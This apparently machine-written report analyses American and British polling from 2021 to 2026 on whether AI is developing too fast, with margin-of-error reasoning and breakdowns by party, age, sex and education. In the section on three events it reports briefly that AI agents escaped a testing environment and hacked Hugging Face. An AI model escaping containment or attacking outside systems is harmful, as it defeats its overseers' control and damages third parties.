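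YouGov has come closest to running a repeated survey. In its poll of 29 May to 1 June 2026, 65% answered "too quickly" (YouGov, 2026). In a similar poll later that summer, 63% did, while 24% answered "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". About as many people had no view in each poll (12% and 11%), so YouGov seems to have repeated its question. If the later poll had the usual margin of error of 3.5 points, the margin on the difference is 4.9 points, and the true change in "too quickly" lies between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3.

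The 65% and 63% results are nearly identical. Adding YouGov's 71% from early May would suggest a steady decline from 71% to 65% to 63%, but that survey worded the question differently.

The total also masks opposite shifts among Republicans, whose share saying "too quickly" fell from 66% to 56%, and independents, whose share rose from 59% to 65%. If each group had about 500 respondents, the margin of error on either change would be around 9 points, so only the Republican fall would exceed it, and only slightly.

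### Concern and excitement since 2021

Pew's longest series on AI asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. It measures an overall feeling about using AI, and a person can be uneasy about chatbots in schools without having a view on how fast companies should build new systems. Pew Research Center (2026) reports the results.

| Date | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
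| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question began with a short definition of AI and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the series with consistent wording starts in December 2022. The 2021 and 2022 results are only one percentage point apart, which suggests that the new wording made little difference.

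The share of respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% to 52% over almost five years, but 14 of those 15 points came in less than eight months, between December 2022 and the start of August 2023. In the same period, the share who felt both equally fell by 10 points and the share who were more excited fell by 5. Concern then stayed between 50% and 52% for the next three years, with a margin of error of 1.8 points on the latest figure. Pew added some telephone interviews to its online surveys during those three years, with no visible effect on the result.

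Concern may have deepened since 2023 even though Pew's results have been flat. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is badly frightened now would give Pew the same answer both times. Fox News polls can detect that change because they ask registered voters how worried they are. In December 2025, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so chance could explain a difference of up to about 4 points. The Fox and Pew results are consistent if the number of concerned Americans hardly changed but those who were concerned became more worried.

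### Whether AI does more harm than good

Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have run an annual survey that asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% said "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so comparing only the first and last results would miss the fall and rise between them. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved for two years, then fell from 31% to 27%.

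The improvement did not last as long among adults under 30. The share of them answering "more harm" was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The national figure in 2025 was 31%, so older adults must have kept it low that year.

Unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain the change. Gallup found that 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people who said AI was worse than humans fell by 7 points for driving and 6 points for giving financial advice. Americans now seem to consider AI more capable but no more beneficial.

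Quinnipiac asks people whether AI will do more harm or more good in their own daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34% and the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Part of the 11-point rise could therefore come from undecided people making up their minds. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose 8 points, from 54% to 62%. The March survey has a margin of error of 3.3 points (Quinnipiac University Poll). If the earlier survey's margin was similar, even the 8-point rise is more than chance would produce.

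Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 55% come from nearly the same question, asked in the same year. The 16-point gap between them is larger than the change in either series since it began. Most of the gap is probably due to Gallup offering the answer "equal amounts", which 52% of its respondents chose.

An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll released in October 2026 shows how easily such a gap can be mistaken for a change in opinion. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, which leaves almost nobody in the middle. The 57% would look like a rise of 18 points within a year if compared with Gallup's 39%, but like hardly any change if compared with Quinnipiac's 55%.

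### Support for developing AI

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults. YouGov drew a random target sample of the population, then picked the members of its opt-in panel who best matched it. Asked how much they supported or opposed the development of AI, 41% of respondents supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% did neither and 10% didn't know.

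Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, modelled two series on that question. Between 2020 and 2022 he surveyed Americans every week on a scale from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support). The average never fell below the midpoint of 4 in 82 weeks, and in April 2022 it was 4.48.

In April 2024 Jones began a daily version, in which he pays 11 new people from the survey website Prolific each day to say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had responded. Jones codes strong disagreement as −3 and strong agreement as +3. The average fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30.

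Jones gives intervals of about 0.05 either way for these averages, which looks too narrow. His comparison of men's and women's answers implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 for individual responses, and 30 days of interviews make 330 people, so the margin on a 30-day average should be about

1.96 × 1.6 / √330 ≈ 0.17

The margin of error on the difference between two such averages is then about 0.25. The average fell by 0.53, about twice that, so the decline still looks real, though it is less than a tenth of the scale.

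Because the question asks whether people agree with a statement, acquiescence (the tendency to agree regardless of content) probably raises the level of support. It shouldn't create a decline unless the kind of person who takes Prolific surveys changed over the period, which Jones can't rule out with an opt-in sample. The format also prevents a comparison with the older series, because the old question offered opposition and support as equal alternatives, while the new one presents a statement in favor. This holds even though the old average of 4.48 was 0.48 above the midpoint of its scale, almost exactly as far above as the daily average in May 2026.

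Jones fitted two straight lines to the daily averages of support and used a statistical procedure to find where they met. In the best fit, they met on 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days, so the true date could be anywhere from mid-March to late May. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year before that date and fell by about 0.98 points a year after it. Jones calls the analysis speculative because it depends on his choice of two straight lines.

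Gallup's results give Jones's turning point some independent support, because Gallup found its lowest share for "more harm" in 2025. The Quinnipiac series begins with a reading published on 16 April 2025, two days before that turning point, so its 11-point rise probably starts from the most favorable opinion of AI in years. The one Quinnipiac series on AI that goes back further supports this. The share of workers who were very or somewhat concerned that AI would make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The increase is 9 points from 2025 but 6 from 2023, and 6 points is about the margin of error for a group of that size.

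Jones's question can't show, as he concludes, that the rapid development of AI hasn't yet made people want to pause it. A person can support further development and also want companies to stop for six months first, or to go more slowly throughout. In 2025, when Jones's average was well above zero, Verasight found 67% in favor of a temporary pause on more powerful systems.

The reasons people give also make it harder to tie falling support to the speed of AI development. About 70% of Jones's respondents wrote at least a sentence explaining their answer, and the odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose about 6.5-fold each year. People who mentioned these may be objecting to the resources AI uses, and slower development would address that only if it also meant fewer data centers.

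### Three events

The table sets three widely reported events beside the readings that one pollster took before and after each.

| Event | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023: technology leaders publish an open letter calling for a pause | Pew, December 2022: 38% more concerned than excited | Pew, July–August 2023: 52% |
| July 2026: OpenAI acknowledges that its agents attacked Hugging Face | YouGov, May–June 2026: 65% "too quickly" | YouGov, later that summer: 63% |
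| September 2026: leaders of AI companies call for a slowdown | none | none |

Pew's 14-point rise spans both the open letter and the months in which millions of people first tried ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two weeks before Pew's December interviews. The two surveys were eight months apart, so we can't tell how much of the rise came before the letter. Jones's surveys can't settle this either, because the weekly ones ended 11 months before the letter and the daily ones began 13 months after it. Any effect of the letter may also have been partly temporary, since support for a pause fell by 8 points between YouGov's two April polls.

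*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source AI community. YouGov found no rise afterwards in the share of people who thought AI was advancing too quickly, though a rise of 2 or 3 points could have gone unnoticed. Most of the longer survey series took their latest published readings too early to show any effect. Jones's published data end on 31 May, and Pew finished its interviews on concern about AI on 28 June.

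No repeated question has results from both before and after the September calls. CBS News and AP-NORC polled soon after the calls began, but neither reported an earlier result for the same question about the speed of AI development.

The tempting substitute is to take Pew's 63% from February as the "before" and AP-NORC's 64% from September as the "after", and to conclude that neither the attack nor the executives' calls had any effect. But the gap between two pollsters has two parts:

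difference between the results = change in opinion + effect of different methods

Here the left side is 1 point, and both terms on the right are unknown. If leaving out "not sure" raised AP-NORC's share by 6 points, the gap between YouGov's two May polls, then opinion fell by 5 points between February and September. If AP-NORC's mention of the U.S. instead lowered the share by 4 points, then opinion rose by 5. Both accounts fit the published figures exactly, before allowing for sampling error.

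Jones's tracker could measure the effect of the next such event, since it runs every day with the same wording. Because its daily sample is small, comparing the 30 days before an event with the 30 days after it would detect only shifts of about 0.25 points or more, which is as much as support has been falling every three months since April 2025. An analyst would also have to subtract the existing decline of about 0.08 points a month before attributing any of the shift to the event.

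### Fear for jobs rose, but the wish to slow down has no record

Three pollsters have each asked the same question about jobs more than once, and two have done so about regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, also asked about data centers. The figures in Annenberg's last three rows come from its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| What people said | Pollster | Earlier | Later | Change |
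| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | Pew | 64%, August 2024 | 71%, June 2026 | +7 |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | Gallup | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 | +6 |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | Quinnipiac | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 | +14 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | Quinnipiac | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 | +5 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 | +3 |
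| AI's impact on the U.S. will be negative | Annenberg | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 | −2 |
| Opposed to new data centers nearby | Annenberg | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | +12 |

The rise in fear for jobs is the best-supported change. Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac each found an increase when they repeated their own questions. Their wordings, samples and time spans differ (Pew asks about the next 20 years, Gallup about the next 10), so an error specific to one pollster can't explain the rise. Quinnipiac found a larger increase, probably in part because of its 2025 starting point.

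Annenberg's survey has an advantage over the others because it drew on a probability-based panel and 1,241 of the 1,320 people it interviewed in June and July had also answered in the spring. Interviewing the same people twice removes much of the chance variation between samples. Among these repeat respondents, opposition to new data centers rose by 12.5 points (range 9 to 16). The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, but the range ran from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 7.1, so there may have been no change. The expectation that AI will harm the country didn't rise. Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July, just before OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack.

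Opposition to data centers rose within four months, so the same panel could evidently detect a real shift. This makes the small changes on regulation and AI's overall impact better evidence that those views were fairly stable. People seem to have turned against data centers that companies might build near their homes, while their broader judgments of AI changed little.

Even fewer repeated surveys cover slowing AI development than cover regulating it. The only question asked more than once was YouGov's on a six-month pause, and support barely changed between April and August 2023. Pew's measure of concern about AI had risen to 52% by that August. Concern may have kept rising after April without increasing support for a pause, but Pew's two surveys don't show when the rise happened.

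CBS News found that concern about jobs is especially pronounced among people who want the government to restrict AI. This was one survey at one date, so it does not show that rising fear for jobs has made more people want AI slowed. People who already wanted restrictions may be readier to expect job losses. Workers who expect AI to cut jobs could also ask for retraining or a tax on the companies that benefit, without wanting slower development.

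No pollster repeated any of the other direction questions with the same wording, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 44-point gap between Public First's result in March 2023 and Quinnipiac's in September 2026 comes from a change in opinion.

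## Who wants slower development

In 2026, a majority of every group of Americans with a published figure said AI development was moving "too fast" or "too quickly". The share ranged from 54% among Republicans in September to 79% among people aged 65 and over in May. The polls differ on which groups, especially which age groups, are most worried.

Some of the disagreement is chance, because a group within a sample has a larger margin of error than the whole sample. Roughly,

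margin for a group ≈ margin for the whole sample / √(the group's share of respondents)

In Pew's February survey, 723 of the 5,119 respondents, or 14%, were under 30. Dividing the survey's overall margin of 1.6 points by the square root of that share gives 4.3 points, the margin Gottfried and colleagues publish for that group. In a poll with an overall margin of 3.5 points, a party that makes up a third of the sample has a margin of about 6 points. The margin on the gap between two such parties is nearly 9 points, so a gap of 5 or 6 points in one poll is weak evidence that the parties differ.

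### Democrats and Republicans

The widest party gap comes from AP-NORC's September poll, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, Labow reports. For a slightly larger poll in April, AP-NORC (2026) gave margins of error of 3.8 points for Democrats and 4.3 for Republicans. Scaling these to the September sample gives about 4.2 and 4.8. The 22-point gap then has a margin of about 6, so chance can't explain it. It is less certain that most Republicans think AI is moving too fast, since their share could be anywhere from 49% to 59%.

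Other pollsters found smaller gaps. YouGov (2026) reports a gap of 9 points in early May, then 5 and 12 points in its next two readings. The table also includes the trade-off questions that Fox News (2026) and TIME broke down by party. The June 2026 figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which breaks down that month's poll by voter group. Where a pollster hasn't published the size of each party group, the margin of error is calculated on the assumption that each made up about a third of the sample.

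| Poll | Kind of question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Margin on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Trade-off | 75% | 75% | 0 | about 8 |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | Pace | 77% | 68% | 9 | about 9 |
| Fox News, 15–18 May 2026 | Trade-off | 83% | 77% | 6 | about 7 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | Pace | 71% | 66% | 5 | about 9 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Trade-off | 74% | 62% | 12 | about 10 |
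| YouGov, 25–27 July 2026 | Pace | 68% | 56% | 12 | about 8 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | Pace | 76% | 54% | 22 | about 6 |

The partisan gap in the table grows from nothing to 22 points in just over two years, but part of that growth may come from question wording. The careful option in the 2024 question mentioned terrorists and foreign adversaries, which gave it extra appeal to Republicans. In the same poll, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to outlaw exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries. If the question had given a different reason for caution, it might have shown a gap even in 2024.

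Democrats were probably more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast. The gap averaged about 9 points across YouGov's three polls, with a margin of error of 5 points. It is unclear whether the gap grew, because the measured increase of 7 points, from 5 to 12, has a margin of error of 12 points. That margin is large because each gap is the difference between two uncertain figures.

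AP-NORC's gap is 13 points wider than YouGov's average, which is more than chance would produce, but only 10 points wider than YouGov's July gap, which chance could just about explain. The parties may have moved apart over the summer. President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown by September, and some Republicans may have followed him. Pew's results on a related subject show how quickly the parties' views can change. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI in 2024, when a Democrat was president. By February 2026, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. The parties had also hardly differed on whether companies would develop AI responsibly, but a 12-point gap opened over the same period.

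Another possible cause is that AP-NORC mentioned the United States, which may have reminded people of competition with other countries. The Los Angeles Times reports that Republicans in the poll were more likely than Democrats to consider economic growth and competing with countries like China highly important. But most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, so the parties seem to differ more over speed than over whether AI needs controlling.

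AP-NORC's definition of the parties is a less likely explanation. In April it counted people who lean toward a party as members, while YouGov reports independents separately. Leaners are presumably less partisan than members, so including them should have narrowed the gap between the parties.

The party gap in the AI Policy Institute's June poll varied with the wording of the question, even though the same voters answered every one. Given a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. But 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Government safety testing had more support among Republicans (65%) than among Democrats (56%). The testing question opened by describing work the federal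 government was already doing with AI companies, so some Democrats may have been judging the Trump administration as much as the idea of testing.

The gap between the parties ranged from 17 points in one direction to 9 in the other within a single questionnaire, a wider range than the table shows across two years. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" in 2026, and the gap may well be growing. To confirm that, AP-NORC would have to repeat its question once, or YouGov would have to repeat its own several more times.

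### Older and younger people

On age, the polls contradict each other about which end of the range is more cautious.

| Poll | Kind of question | Youngest group | Oldest group | More cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axios and Harris, 2025 | Trade-off | 74% (Gen Z) | 91% (baby boomers) | Older |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Trade-off | not reported | not reported | Younger |
| Fox News, January 2026 | Pace | not reported | not reported | Older |
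| Pew, February 2026 | Pace | 61% to 65% | 61% to 65% | Neither |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | Pace | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65 and over) | Older |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Trade-off | 55% (18–34) | 78% (65 and over) | Older |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pace | not reported | not reported | Younger |

Two of the gaps with published figures clearly exceed their margins of error. YouGov's 15-point gap has a margin of about 11 points, and the AI Policy Institute's 23-point gap has a margin of about 12. In the Axios poll, millennials were the least cautious generation at 63%, which is 11 points below Gen Z, the youngest adults, and 28 points below boomers. Axios doesn't give each generation's sample size, but the 28-point gap would exceed its margin even with only 100 people in each group. The 11-point gap would need at least 135 people in each group to exceed its margin, and more after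 weighting.

Gaps reported without figures are harder to judge. In a Fox poll of 1,000 voters, the gap between the under-30s and the over-65s would have to be about 10 points to be unlikely to be due to chance. According to the AP story in the Los Angeles Times, people under 30 are more concerned about pace than people aged 60 or over. In a sample the size of AP-NORC's, that gap would have to be about 8 points to meet the same standard.

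Pew's large probability sample gives the best evidence on how age relates to views about the pace of AI development. All its age groups fell within 4 points of one another, and the margin of error on the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is about 5 points. A strong and lasting effect of age should have appeared in this sample.

Fox's December 2025 question and the Axios question both posed trade-offs, yet older people were more cautious on one and less cautious on the other, so the kind of question doesn't explain the conflict. How the options were described may matter more. Fox linked fast development to a lead over China, while Axios linked it to breakthroughs and a risk of mistakes. Older people do seem to value a national lead more. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 87% of voters aged 65 and over put keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage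 ahead of developers' freedom to innovate, compared with 54% of voters under 35.

A result in the same poll counts against this explanation. Before choosing between faster development and more safety review, voters read that some leaders wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors". Only 9% of the oldest voters chose speed, compared with 28% of the youngest. But unlike Fox's, the option for faster development didn't itself mention those competitors, so the appeal may have been weaker.

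Some of the age gap in the opt-in polls may come from young people answering carelessly, which can make a popular option look less popular. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 94% of the oldest voters and 74% of the youngest wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, a gap that is hard to explain by opinion alone. The institute weighted respondents by whether they passed attention checks, which should reduce the effect of careless answers but may not remove it. Careless answers on opt-in panels can't explain Fox's January result, though, since Fox drew its sample from a voter file.

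Young people's views may also have changed during 2026. Their general attitude to AI had been getting worse for some time. Fox News reports that the share of voters under 30 who were extremely or very worried about AI rose 13 points in the two years to December 2025, compared with 7 points among all voters. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found for the first time that a majority of adults under 30 (55%) were more concerned than excited about AI. Gallup also found that attitudes had soured in this age group. AP-NORC's September result could be the first sign that this unease is turning into a belief that AI is developing too fast.

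People who are uneasy about AI don't always say it is moving too fast. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over, but the two groups gave nearly the same answer on pace. At the end of May, YouGov still found adults under 45 more likely than older adults to call the pace about right, by 28% to 18%. If AP-NORC's result for young people reflects a real reversal, it happened over a single summer, so the result needs repeating before anyone treats it as a trend.

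### Women and men

The difference between women and men is smaller than some of the age gaps but much more consistent. In Pew's February survey, 68% of women and 58% of men said AI was advancing too quickly, and men were about 10 points more likely to say the pace was right. The gap has a margin of error of 3 points. Women were also more cautious than men on Fox's pace question in January and its trade-off question in December. On the December question, mothers were more likely than fathers to favor caution.

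The AI Policy Institute found the same 10-point gap between women and men when voters chose between a temporary ban and no regulation, with 68% of women and 58% of men choosing the ban. The margin of error on that gap is about 8 points. Among men, 26% chose no regulation, compared with 10% of women.

Women in this poll were more willing than men to hold AI back, but they didn't show more support for every kind of oversight. On government safety testing, 55% of women and 64% of men were in favor. The gap was partly because more women were unsure (22%, compared with 14% of men). Among people who took a side, 71% of women and 74% of men were in favor.

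The larger share of women among Democrats explains little, if any, of the party gap. In the institute's sample, women made up 64% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. If women are 10 points more cautious than men in both parties, that 17-point difference adds less than 2 points to the party gap (17% of 10).

### Education, income and race

The June poll from the AI Policy Institute is the main source on differences by education. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters supported a temporary ban, both among those with a college degree and those without. When the alternative was regulatory guardrails, 25% of voters without a degree chose the ban, compared with 13% of graduates, a gap with a margin of error of about 7 points. Graduates were more likely to choose safety review over faster development, by 75% to 65%, and that 10-point gap is just outside its margin of error of 9 points.

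So people without a degree aren't less cautious overall. Those who want a stop seem less willing than graduates to accept regulation instead, perhaps because they have less faith that it will work. People without a degree were also more likely to be unsure, and graduates may find it easier to compare two policies described in several sentences each.

The published write-ups of these polls don't break down answers about pace or trade-offs by income. The closest result is from Pew, which found that 33% of upper-income adults expected AI to harm society, compared with 42% of middle-income and 40% of lower-income adults. But expectations of harm can differ from views on speed, as they did among adults under 30.

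Most people in every racial and ethnic group Pew reported answered "too quickly". The share was roughly 60% or higher among Asian, Hispanic and White adults, and above 50% among Black adults. The margins of error are 4.4 points for Hispanic adults, 4.9 for Black adults and 5.6 for Asian adults, so the survey could reliably detect only fairly large differences between groups. Fox News found White voters more likely than nonwhite voters to say the use of AI was moving too fast, but gave no figures. The AI Policy Institute's poll is little help in comparing groups because it included only 55 Hispanic voters, for whom the margin of error is about 18 points.

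### People who use AI and people who don't

Pew's report on its February survey doesn't give chatbot users' and non-users' answers about the pace of AI separately, so it doesn't show whether people who use AI are less worried about its speed, as one might expect. The sample included about 2,600 users and 2,500 non-users, enough to detect a gap of a little over 3 points.

The results by age allow a rough estimate of how much chatbot use affects opinion. About two thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over, a difference of 43 points. The largest gap Pew found between age groups in the share answering "too quickly" was 4 points. If chatbot use were the only thing that affected the answer, users would be at most about 9 points less likely than non-users to say "too quickly" (4 ÷ 0.43). This estimate is weak because older people may differ from younger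 ones in ways that hide the effect of use.

Differences between other groups in the same survey also suggest that AI use has a limited effect on views about pace. Asian adults are the heaviest users and the only racial or ethnic group more likely to expect AI to help them personally than to harm them, by 41% to 20%, yet most of them think it is advancing too quickly. Men and women use chatbots at almost the same rate but differ by 10 points on pace.

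How much people use AI may matter more to their views than whether they use it at all. In a survey from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked what impact people expected AI to have. Among non-users, 46% expected a negative impact, as did 47% of light users. Among heavy users, 34% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one. The question wasn't about pace, and it is unclear whether heavy use makes people more hopeful about AI or hopeful people use it more.

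### Other countries

Outside the United States, the closest match to the American questions about pace comes from Britain. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey for which YouGov collected the data. Respondents chose whether the current pace of AI advances was "too fast, too slow, about right", or said they weren't sure.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
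| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom, December 2025 | 65% | 19% | 2% | 14% |
| United States, Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| United States, YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |

The British figures are within 2 points of Pew's on every answer. The survey covered 2,911 adults, including extra respondents from ethnic minorities and marginal constituencies, and Stone gives a margin of error of 2.7 points after weighting. The margin on the difference from Pew's "too quickly" figure is then about 3 points. Comparing an opt-in poll with a probability poll requires a larger allowance, roughly 10 points, so the two countries could differ by several points in either direction without these surveys showing it. A large difference, such as an evenly split British public, is unlikely.

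Stone, who heads the research group Diffusion, interprets the result as a public "that feels overtaken by a technology it did not ask for". That goes beyond the answers, since a person can choose "too fast" and still be glad to have the technology. Stone also writes advice for people who want to win votes on AI regulation, but the question itself is neutral.

In the British survey, voters who had left Labour, the governing party, since the 2024 election were more likely to say AI was moving too fast than those who had stayed. This resembles the party gap in the United States, where supporters of the party out of power are more likely to say so. Perhaps people who distrust a government are more likely to think it is letting AI move too fast, but two countries are too few to establish a pattern.

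British polling also shows majority support for safety over speed. Stone cites a late-2025 result from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, in which 89% thought safety should take priority over speed even if that slowed development. This is higher than Gallup's 80% for keeping safety rules and close to the 86% in Quinnipiac's September poll who supported safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Stone gives no figure for the opposing side, so it is unclear whether respondents chose between two options or agreed with a single statement. If they agreed with a single statement, Quinnipiac's figure is the better comparison.

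There appear to be no published results from Canada, Australia, the European Union or Asia between 2023 and 2026 on questions similar enough to these to compare. General questions about trust in AI are not a substitute, because a person may distrust AI without having a view on how fast it should be developed, or trust it and still want companies to slow down. Australia may be the first of these places to have a comparable figure, since Stone says the same research method is already in use there.

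## How firmly people hold the view

Majorities of women and men, and of Democrats and Republicans, say AI is moving too fast, but some of them may have formed that opinion only when a pollster asked. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He studied Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

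A simple model turns this into a share of guessers. Suppose a share g of people pick a side at random each time and everyone else always gives the same answer. Half of the guessers will land on the same side twice by luck, so

share taking the same side twice = 1 − g/2

Setting this to 0.65 gives g = 0.7, which means seven in ten people were guessing. National totals could still look steady, because the switches would cancel out.

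Converse had another reason to think that people were guessing rather than changing their minds. The interviews asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If they had been changing their minds gradually, their answers should have changed more in four years than in two. The political scientist Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews in 1975 and blamed most of the instability on vague questions, which even someone with a settled view might answer differently each time.

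### How much guessing the AI polls allow

Applying Converse's test to AI requires interviewing the same people at least twice. Annenberg did this in its 2026 surveys, but it reported only changes in the totals, not how many individuals switched. Opposition to data centers rose 12.5 points, so at least one person in eight changed their answer. On AI's overall impact, 42% expected harm in the spring and 39% in the summer, which could mean that anywhere from almost nobody to four in five people switched. The 2026 polls on the pace of AI also report only totals.

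Opinions can change while the total stays the same, as happened on a related question. Pew Research Center found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly in both 2024 and 2026, but a 12-point gap between the parties opened over that period. If the parties are about equal in size, roughly 6 adults in 100 must have changed their answers, half in each direction, unless people changed parties instead of opinions. The changes followed party lines, so they don't look like guessing.

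Even without repeat interviews, the answers on pace show that few people can have guessed at random. Someone picking blindly among "too quickly", "too slowly" and "at about the right pace" would choose "too slowly" a third of the time. Only 2% of Pew's respondents chose it, so at most about 6% were guessing this way. Few can have simply ticked the first answer either, because Pew varied whether "too quickly" or "too slowly" came first.

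More respondents could have been guessing in AP-NORC's poll, where 8% chose "too slowly". If guesses were split evenly among the three answers, up to 24% of respondents could have been guessing. Without them, the share choosing "too quickly" would rise from 64% to about 74%.

This means the majority does not come from the random answers Converse described, but people can answer without much thought and still lean the same way. The political scientist John Zaller argued in the 1990s that most people hold several conflicting ideas about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind first. If most recent news about AI has been alarming, "too quickly" will come to mind easily, even for someone who has never considered how fast AI should advance. A majority of this kind could stay steady for years and then shift when the news changed.

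Some of the majority are probably such people. In Pew's February survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 48% had heard or read "a lot" about it. So at least 15% of adults, about a quarter of those who answered "too quickly", gave that answer without having heard or read a lot about AI.

### What growing experience did to the worry

Americans have had more and more information to base a judgment on. Pew's topline gives five measurements of how much people have heard or read about AI.

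| Date | A lot | A little | Nothing at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 56% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 53% | 6% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| February 2026 | 48% | 48% | 3% |

Until 2026, Pew began the question with a one-sentence definition of AI. Dropping it could have affected the 2026 result, but 21 of the 22 points of growth in the share answering "a lot" came earlier.

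Use grew as well. In August 2024, 33% of adults said they had ever used a chatbot, and in February 2026, 49% said they ever use one. The later wording leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the real growth may be larger than 16 points. Pew's figures for ChatGPT alone go back further, rising from 18% in July 2023 to 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026, when the wording changed in the same way.

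The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI jumped to 52% by August 2023, when fewer than one in five had used ChatGPT, and stayed at about that level while use more than doubled. The jump therefore probably came mostly from what people had heard about AI rather than from using it. The steady level of concern since then is evidence against the idea that the public is wary mainly because it hasn't tried the technology.

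The evidence doesn't rule out that using AI makes people less concerned about it. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users were 12 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to have a negative impact. If using AI caused that whole difference, a 26-point rise in use would have lowered national concern by only about 3 points (0.26 × 12), and by less if many of the new users were light users, who were as negative as non-users. A fall that small would be barely distinguishable from chance in Pew's surveys, and a few negative news stories could offset it.

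In Pew's February survey, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots help their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. On relationships with other people, 13% said chatbots help and 15% said they hurt. Someone can value chatbots for work and still worry about their effects elsewhere.

### Strength of feeling

People who feel strongly tend to change their answers less often, and strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled adults from Ipsos's probability-based panel from 9 to 13 October 2026, and 17% called AI extremely bad for society while 2% called it extremely good (Guskin, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC News). About three in ten of the 57% who called it bad chose "extremely", compared with one in twenty of the 42% who called it good.

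Pew's February survey found the same imbalance with a different question. 20% of adults expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be very negative, and 4% expected it to be very positive. The milder answers were closer, at 20% somewhat negative and 12% somewhat positive.

People are more evenly divided about AI's effect on their own lives. In the October poll, 50% called AI good for them personally and 49% called it bad, though more chose "extremely bad" (15%) than "extremely good" (3%). So at least 8% of adults think AI is bad for society but not for themselves. Their view of its effect on society must rest partly on what they have read or heard, or on harm to other people, which again suggests that the news is a source of the wariness.

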